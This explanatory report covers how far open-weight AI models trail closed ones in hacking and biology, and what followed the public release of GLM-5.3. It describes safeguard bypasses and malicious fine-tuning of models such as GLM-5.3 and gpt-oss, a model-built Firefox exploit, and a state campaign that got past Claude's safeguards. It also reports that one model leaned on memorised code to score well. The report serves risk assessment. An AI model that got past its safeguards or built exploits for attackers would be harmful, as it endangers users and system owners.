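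Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, so its results couldn't show how long open developers would need to match the much stronger closed models of April 2026.

### Other estimates

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was comparable to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which matches the result from AISI's short tasks. GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

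Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5.7 months in offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm measured task length by how long a human expert would need, and rated each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time. That length has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

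Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. It had put the average at three months and about 7 points the previous October. The general lag may therefore have grown slightly while the cyber lag narrowed, though a one-month change is too small to mean much.

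Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out about eight months apart, twice the average lag, so a gap in points doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate.

Epoch estimates a longer lag for cyber alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put the same model about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, saw GLM-5.3 follow a progression that had begun in closed models with GPT-5.2, a model eight months older, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight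 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Several | Cyber | 5.7 months |
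| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The lag is longer for someone with an ordinary graphics card, which can't run the strongest open-weight models. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, according to its *Open-weight models*.

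### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test probably matters most. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show almost no gap on some tests and a very large one on others:

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
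| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the top on the science questions, so the test can't separate them. The problems in SWE-Bench Verified are public, so a model may have seen them in training. GLM-5.2 does far worse than the closed models on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI's own software test placed it significantly below even Opus 4.6.

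The gap also depends on whether the task is finding a flaw or exploiting it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. It trailed badly on ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw and has to build a working attack. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so on these results GLM-5.2 may be closer to the frontier for them than for attackers.

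How much computing testers allow can matter more than the lag. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens, and on 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much from a larger budget, which the study may not settle, an attacker could make up for a six-month lag by letting a cheap model run longer.

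### Kimi K3 and later models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together before then. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models, on average |
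|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 never produced one, so the difference between 32.2% and 76.2% understates its disadvantage for an attacker who needs that kind of exploit.

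It did complete "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A one-in-ten success rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the runs are independent and the true rate is 10%, ten more runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 runs about a 90% chance. A real network would make this harder. The exercise has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the target. A failed attempt against a real company could also put it on guard against the next one.

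The institutes call their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work.

Moonshot removed material related to hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used in later training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company says the model scores 81.0% on its internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. If accurate, they fit the view that hacking ability is hard to filter out of a model that can program, because the filtered version lost about a tenth of its score and still beat its predecessor.

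Moonshot says it doesn't want to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, Moonshot could publish a more dangerous one and still keep to its aim.

Two tests from November suggest the gap has become small for some kinds of attack. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises an article in WIRED. In the harder scenario, where the model had to use one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to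 $46 with OpenAI's model.

In the other test, by the Israeli security firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models. A Security wrote the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the closed models were commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI and did not include the strongest restricted systems. Safeguards may also have lowered some of the closed models' scores.

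These results are compatible with the wide gap that the institutes found in July, because the open-weight models are newer and breaking into web applications is a different skill from building a browser exploit. But the results make a single figure for the lag in cyber capabilities look less meaningful.

### What restricted access withheld in July 2026

CAISI's July scores give a rough measure of what Anthropic achieved by restricting Mythos Preview. Mythos scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21.4:

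57.2 − 21.4 = 35.8 points

An attacker without access to Mythos could still download GLM-5.2, so restricting access denied the attacker Mythos's 35.8-point lead over that model. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights, the attacker could have downloaded Mythos too.

The calculation assumes that attackers couldn't get more from the closed models already on sale. But GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 with its system-level safeguards off, and someone who bypassed them in the public version could in principle have matched that score. If so, restricting Mythos withheld only 16.5 points, and the other 19.3 depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards held. The points measure how many stages of exploitation a model reached, not uplift.

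The release of Kimi K3 soon reduced how much capability restrictions withheld. In the joint assessment, it narrowed the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading American ones from 51.8 points to 44.0, or by about 15%. These scores shouldn't be mixed with those from the other report, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 instead of 24.4.

### The lag in biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. No institute appears to have published an estimate of how many months behind open models are in dangerous biology.

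The gap in knowledge appears to be small. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, and scored 74.5% to Opus's 79.5% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems. Beam also scored above the median expert on pathogen questions. But the GPQA scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much, and neither science test covers the work that would matter most to an attacker.

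A lag in test scores may matter less in biology than in cyber. The novices in the uplift trials got much less out of their models than they could have, so a slightly weaker model might have helped them about as much. The gap between open-weight and frontier models could matter more for a trained biologist who can make full use of a model. No published trial has compared the two kinds of model with either novices or trained biologists.

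### Training a capable model from scratch

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, someone could still train a model without safeguards. This becomes cheaper every year, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the speed vary widely. If the computing needed falls *k* times a year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log k

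Suppose that matching some dangerous model would take $100 million of computing today. With that invented starting cost and a constant price for computing:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until the cost is $10 million | Years until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

At a rate of 3 times a year, governments would have about four years before a group with $1 million could afford the computing, but at 60 times a year they would have little more than one. Cheaper chips would shorten these times.

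Besides money for computing, a developer needs access to chips, which export controls make harder for some buyers to get. A small group could rent them, but would have to do so for a long time without the provider becoming suspicious.

Data is another obstacle, and developers are using more of it. According to Epoch AI, the ratio of training data to active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token) in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Developers have trained recent models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as researchers considered optimal in 2022. Someone also has to build practice tasks with reliable scoring for later training.

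Skill is probably the hardest to acquire quickly. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. The company released its first GLM model in March 2021 and took another five years to produce GLM-5.2. A newcomer could move faster by copying published methods, but some of what makes training cheaper isn't public. The newcomer would also have to pay for staff and failed training runs, costs the table doesn't include.

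Z.ai gives a rough idea of the size of organisation that can train such models independently. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, though it could also spend its investors' money. That revenue is tiny next to that of the leading American companies but far beyond a terrorist cell's means. For the next few years, independent training seems much more realistic for states and established companies than for small groups. Another Chinese company, 360 Technology, has already claimed to have its own version of Mythos, Axios reports.

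A small group also has little reason to train a model from scratch while strong open-weight models are available, because altering one costs far less. Falling training costs matter most because they limit what restrictions could achieve. If governments stopped all open releases of models with a certain ability, they would delay its spread, and the length of the delay would depend on which row of the table is most accurate.

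### Training on closed models' answers

Developers of open models may be reducing their costs through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked about this, and The Decoder's article includes no reply from Moonshot.

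The public evidence for these accusations is thin. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on exploits, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the collected answers would contain little about hacking. That explanation is reasonable, but Moonshot might also just not have caught up yet, since building exploits is very difficult and the best closed models had learned to do it only a few months earlier. There was also little time for distillation, since Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June and Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July.

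GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. CAISI found that it lagged by four months in cyber and six months overall, but if blocked answers had held it back, it should have lagged further in cyber than overall. Z.ai might have distilled models with weaker filters or built the cyber ability itself, and test results can't show which. Stronger evidence would come from the closed developers' records of who sent large numbers of requests, or from the accused companies' training data.

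People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed that models made through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this used to be true but no longer always is, and cites the cyber ability of GLM-5.1 as an exception.

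Distillation can also transfer abilities that a closed model's refusals were meant to withhold, because a model trained on its answers to harmless requests learns much of the same programming and reasoning.

Restricting a model to a few trusted partners keeps attackers from using it and competitors from collecting its answers. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, they should therefore lag further behind on abilities that closed developers never offer to the public. If they are mostly making progress on their own, restricted access would do little to slow them down.

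## GLM-5.3: a model strong at hacking becomes downloadable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders. From about the end of August, Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities. These two releases are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on whether publishing a dangerous model's weights leads to more attacks, although too much else changed in those months to isolate the effect.

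### From restriction to release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off general sale (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The company worried less about the model finding flaws than about it exploiting them. Mythos Preview could combine separate flaws into a complete attack, which was one of the main reasons for restricting it (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026).

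Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the defenders who got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed, or how many users installed the fixes.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these figures at the time. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. When Anthropic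 later ran ExploitBench itself, GLM-5.3 came close to the older Mythos Preview.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime, and KrASIA reported that the most sensitive cyber functions would at first be open only to partners and verified users. Z.ai could enforce these limits only until it released the weights, and it admitted that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 afterward. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts such temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

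The company presented the release as good for defenders, who it said need an "open shield". It claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But GLM-5.3's partners had a two-week head start, while the defenders in Project Glasswing had more than four months before a comparable model became public.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

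Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. The fullest press account is by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds some of the comparisons:

| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
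| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) | – |
| Full control of the target program, in an internal test | 4% | 6% | 0% |

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance. The total of 410 attempts also makes the result look more precise than it is. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so there were presumably ten attempts at each. If so, a model that exploited the same five flaws every time would score 50 and never exploit the other 36.

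The internal test used 100 randomly selected tasks, so GLM-5.3 succeeded on about four and Mythos Preview on about six. The other open-weight models succeeded on none. GLM-5.3's lead over them could also be luck, though it is consistent with its lead elsewhere.

In one Anthropic experiment, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3, which built a working attack on a browser from previously unknown flaws. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

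These were security researchers, who know which targets are promising and can tell when a model has gone wrong. The experiments are good evidence that GLM-5.3 saves an expert a lot of time. They are weaker evidence about novices, because an expert may give the model advice in 20 minutes that a novice couldn't.

Anthropic, which chose and ran the tests, sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and, as Tom's Hardware notes, is considering a stock market listing. The best reason to believe its results is that others found much the same. In an assessment published earlier, on 17 September, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It put the model about four months behind the American frontier, including models available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced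 Mythos Preview, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate.

The security testing firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete even one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Closed models were still far ahead. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, though the tests were not identical.

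So GLM-5.3 roughly matched the model that Anthropic had restricted in April, but by the autumn that model was no longer the frontier.

In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, so its score may overstate its ability to find unknown flaws. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code in this way as well. ExploitBench uses known flaws in a public program, so memory may have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview there too.

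### What two weeks of safety work achieved

GLM-5.3 refused directly malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but simple methods usually got past the refusals:

| Version and request | How often GLM-5.3 went along with it |
|---|---|
| Original model, openly malicious request | Never |
| Original model, first simple bypass | 64% |
| Original model, second simple bypass | 92% |
| Altered model | 100% |

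The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. But nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights, so the last row doesn't compare how well the two companies trained their models. The first bypass gives the fairest comparison, since anyone who can type a request to a closed model can try it. Anthropic tried only simple attacks, so the result doesn't show that Claude would withstand skilled testers like UK AISI's.

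Altering the model reduced its ability only slightly. Anthropic's altered copy refused only 2% to 3% of requests in two of three harmful sets, down from more than 90%, and it did about as well as before on general science. Other developers had already published altered versions within days of the launch, so anyone willing to download one could avoid whatever safeguards Z.ai had added to the weights in its two weeks of safety work.

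Running an altered copy is harder than finding one. Tom's Hardware points out that the full model needs an enormous amount of computing power to work at a useful speed. A criminal group could rent the machines, though, and attackers may not need an altered copy, because the official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

The most worrying evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from an experiment that exploited Firefox's patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing the code that fixes a flaw in the browser and most users receiving the update. During this gap, anyone who can work out what the new code fixes also knows how to attack the old version. Working that out used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers did it.

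*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3. The researchers tested the model on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public when that version came out.

GLM-5.3 compromised all six. In each case it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and the visitor only had to open the page. An attack on one version cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

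Memorization can't explain this result, because Z.ai announced the model in August, before Mozilla released any of these versions. It might explain some of Irregular's results.

The six successes in six attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks weren't independent. Every attack on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. The model still had to combine several stages to get past Firefox's protections, which took much more than reading a patch and working out the flaw it fixed.

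The $1,000 figure also leaves out most of what Epoch spent. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The cost per version would be closer to $1,000 for someone who kept attacking new versions or who received a working set-up from someone else. Epoch meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but the information the model had fits that description better than the people who prepared the experiment do.

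Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic did get GLM-5.3-Flash to build an attack from a published Chrome flaw, but its researcher gave the model information about two known flaws, which made the task easier than working out a flaw from new code.

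None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused any of the work. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise acted as an attacker would.

Epoch didn't give the same task to people without a model, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. Epoch also didn't test a closed model with safeguards, which might have refused or done the job just as well.

Whichever model an attacker uses, the remedy is to shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users getting it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public seven days before users get it, an attacker who needs 48 hours to turn it into a working attack has five days to use that attack, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. If users got the fix within a day, the slower attacker would be too late and the faster one would have at most 12 hours. Epoch also advises companies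 to keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, though it expects AI to get better at working out fixes from finished programs whose code isn't public.

This weakens one argument for restricting models like Mythos Preview, which is that it gives defenders a head start on finding and fixing flaws. Attackers can learn from each published fix and target users who haven't installed it, so finding ten thousand vulnerabilities early helps much less if the fixes reach users slowly.

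### The attacks of autumn 2026

Between 16 and 23 October, so many serious flaws became public that security workers called the month "Black October". The most alarming were two in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs about 70% of websites. People soon called these two flaws PHP2Shell.

Closed models played a large part in finding them. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, while Wiz, which Google owns, used its own. Calif had working exploits in early August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public. Experts had known about some of the underlying weaknesses for years but thought them too complex to use. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a Wiz researcher told WIRED no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one".

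Details leaked before a fix was ready. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions later. The Guardian reported that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed updates. On 24 October, WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation still knew of no successful attack.

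That changed two days later, when the security firm Dream Research reported that someone had used the flaws to take over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows up on this and the month's other cases. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) covers a Linux flaw that became prominent soon afterwards.

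| Where the flaw was | When a fix came out | Attacks known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP (PHP2Shell) | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over, and millions of failed or unconfirmed attempts elsewhere |
| Brotli, a compression program | 21 October | American authorities list it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a media server | Early August | Criminals installed software that mines cryptocurrency or redirects internet traffic |
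| GitLab, a site for developing software | 21 October | None reported for the most severe flaw, but attackers used an earlier one |
| Linux, in the handling of internet connections | Mid-October | People searching for vulnerable servers, but no mass attack |

In April, Chmura predicted more exploitation of known flaws that users hadn't patched. The Plex attacks matched that prediction. Attackers could use a known flaw because many people hadn't installed a fix released more than two months earlier.

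On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions, according to a TechCrunch report that Lambert cites. As he says, the cryptocurrency industry already had a long history of such thefts, so another one is weak evidence of what AI has changed.

No public evidence appears to link any of the autumn's attacks to an open-weight model. The firewall case comes closest. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit and didn't identify a model.

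Hacktron's own test is slight evidence that the people who took over the firewalls didn't rely on an open model. An attack on PHP has to be adapted to each target. Closed frontier models did this in hours, but none of the open models Hacktron tried succeeded. The attackers may have used a closed model, or had the skill to adapt the attack themselves. Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow.

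In August, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attackers may not have used an open-weight model, because an open-source agent is software that can also direct a closed model. The attack also came before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

Closed models have contributed to attacks. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports Anthropic's account of a September 2025 campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese state got past Claude's safeguards and used the model against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The Chinese embassy called the attribution to China unfounded.

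### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" with an open Mythos. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. He partly backed away from this claim on 30 October, after Black October.

He has retreated more on what "fine" means than on what he expects to happen. He now foresees an expensive and difficult period as the software industry is forced to change how it works. He thinks people who already expected trouble from AI could still call that fine, while people who didn't would find the word too mild. He takes reports that emergency security teams are overstretched as a sign that the system is working, but they could just as well be a sign that it is close to its limit.

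Some critics told Lambert that leading AI safety figures had never predicted a true disaster. He replied that how people hear a warning is what matters. That is a weak defence, because a forecast should be judged by what the forecaster said. He didn't need it, since he had found a prominent podcaster who used almost exactly those words. He has more respect for the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction that Mythos in attackers' hands "would be chaos". Lambert says the chaos has so far been limited to people who run large digital products.

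Epoch's experiment illustrates Lambert's point that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The web page could read a visitor's files, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it and then use the stolen data.

In July, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* had already argued against relying on this. He thinks most criminal hacking has no single bottleneck, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could transform it. One person could manage a team of agents through every stage of a break-in. If Saxe is right, building new exploits matters less than steady help with ordinary work, and an open-weight model could do a lot of damage without matching Mythos. Irregular's tests give him some support, because GLM-5.3 completed three attacks that each had several dependent stages, but it failed at the other ten, and all the tests took place in simulated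 networks.

GLM-5.3's first weeks are also a poor test of Lambert's claim, which was about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had become public in April. When GLM-5.3 became public, defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months. If little went wrong in September, one possible reason is that restricting Mythos Preview worked.

Six quiet weeks are also weak evidence in themselves. Suppose that the release of GLM-5.3 caused one extra major attack every six months on average. The chance of seeing none in the first six weeks would be

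e^(−6/26) ≈ 79%

Even if it caused one a month, there would be about a 25% chance of none in that time. Criminals also need time to build tools around a new model, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened.

### Open and closed models in the same attack

Investigators are much more likely to learn that an attacker used a closed model than an open one. Anthropic could describe the September 2025 campaign because it had the hackers' conversations, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no such record with Z.ai. Suppose attackers used closed models in 20 attacks and open models in another 20, and investigators identified the model in half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second. The public would hear of ten attacks with closed models and one with an open model.

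So although no autumn attack was traced to an open model, this is only weak evidence that open models played no part. It does count against the most dramatic predictions, because people would have noticed a collapse of basic services whatever caused it.

The timing doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the surge in serious disclosures either. The surge came about seven weeks after the model's release, but closed models had been improving too, and companies were using them to search for flaws on a huge scale. Hackaday reports that in one run in mid-October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working exploits for Linux at a cost of about $1.2 million. The exploits are for attackers who already have some access to a machine, and OpenAI is reporting the flaws so that developers can fix them. Such work would sharply increase the number of disclosed vulnerabilities even if no attacker had ever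 downloaded GLM-5.3.

Open and closed models can also contribute to the same attack. For example, a defender could use a closed model to find a flaw in some software. Once the developer publishes a fix, an attacker could give it to an open-weight model, which builds an exploit before users have updated. The flaw might have stayed hidden for years without the closed model, and the attacker might not have been able to exploit it in time without the open one, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them.

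Epoch's experiment complicates the comparison further, because it didn't depend on the weights being published. The researchers paid companies to run GLM-5.3 for them, and Z.ai's own service didn't refuse. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and run its service in the same way, the attacks on Firefox would have worked just as well. Publication matters for future use, because Z.ai could start blocking such work on its own service but can't stop anyone who has a copy.

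A better test would compare targets that GLM-5.3 can attack with similar ones it can't. Firefox and Chrome are a possible pair, based on Epoch's results. If open weights are adding to the danger, attacks that exploit the patch gap should have increased more against Firefox than against Chrome since August. Improvements in closed models would presumably affect both browsers, so they would explain less of the difference.

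The comparison would still be imperfect, because Chrome has far more users, which makes it more attractive to attackers, and a stronger open-weight model could soon remove the difference between the two browsers. Mozilla and Google would also have to publish how many such attacks they detect. Investigators could help by reporting which model they find on an attacker's server and whether they find signs of AI.

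## Testing an open model before release

Before deciding whether to release an open-weight model, the developer has to estimate how dangerous other people could make it, because attacks reveal this only after release.

### Why counting refusals isn't enough

Developers of open-weight models have often reported tests of how reliably their models refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI points out that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

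Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. One test consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored higher than the experts. Some of the improvement came from the new training, but much of the knowledge was presumably already in the weights.

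Testing the released version of a model gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing it after retraining also gives a lower bound, because attackers may think of something the testers didn't and will have better tools in a year, but the results are much closer to what an attacker could get.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to train a similar model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused and still performed well on general tests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI didn't publish any of these versions.

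For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety rules. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

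The biology results combine figures from the study with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | gpt-oss lower, but above the experts | No clear difference |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers | gpt-oss one point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
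| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | gpt-oss lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | gpt-oss lower | Clearly better than all three |

On the last three tests, no model reached the expert score in the table. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek.

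On the test of unpublished protocols, gpt-oss had a clear lead over every other open model in the comparison. This is the least comfortable result for OpenAI because the test comes closest to measuring tacit knowledge. Scientists wrote the questions from procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't online.

The retrained gpt-oss's lead over other open models may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. The others might have improved as much with the same retraining. When the researchers compared the released gpt-oss, without web access, with the other open models, at least one of the others did about as well on most tests. A fair comparison would retrain every model in the same way, but OpenAI says it didn't have the capacity to do this.

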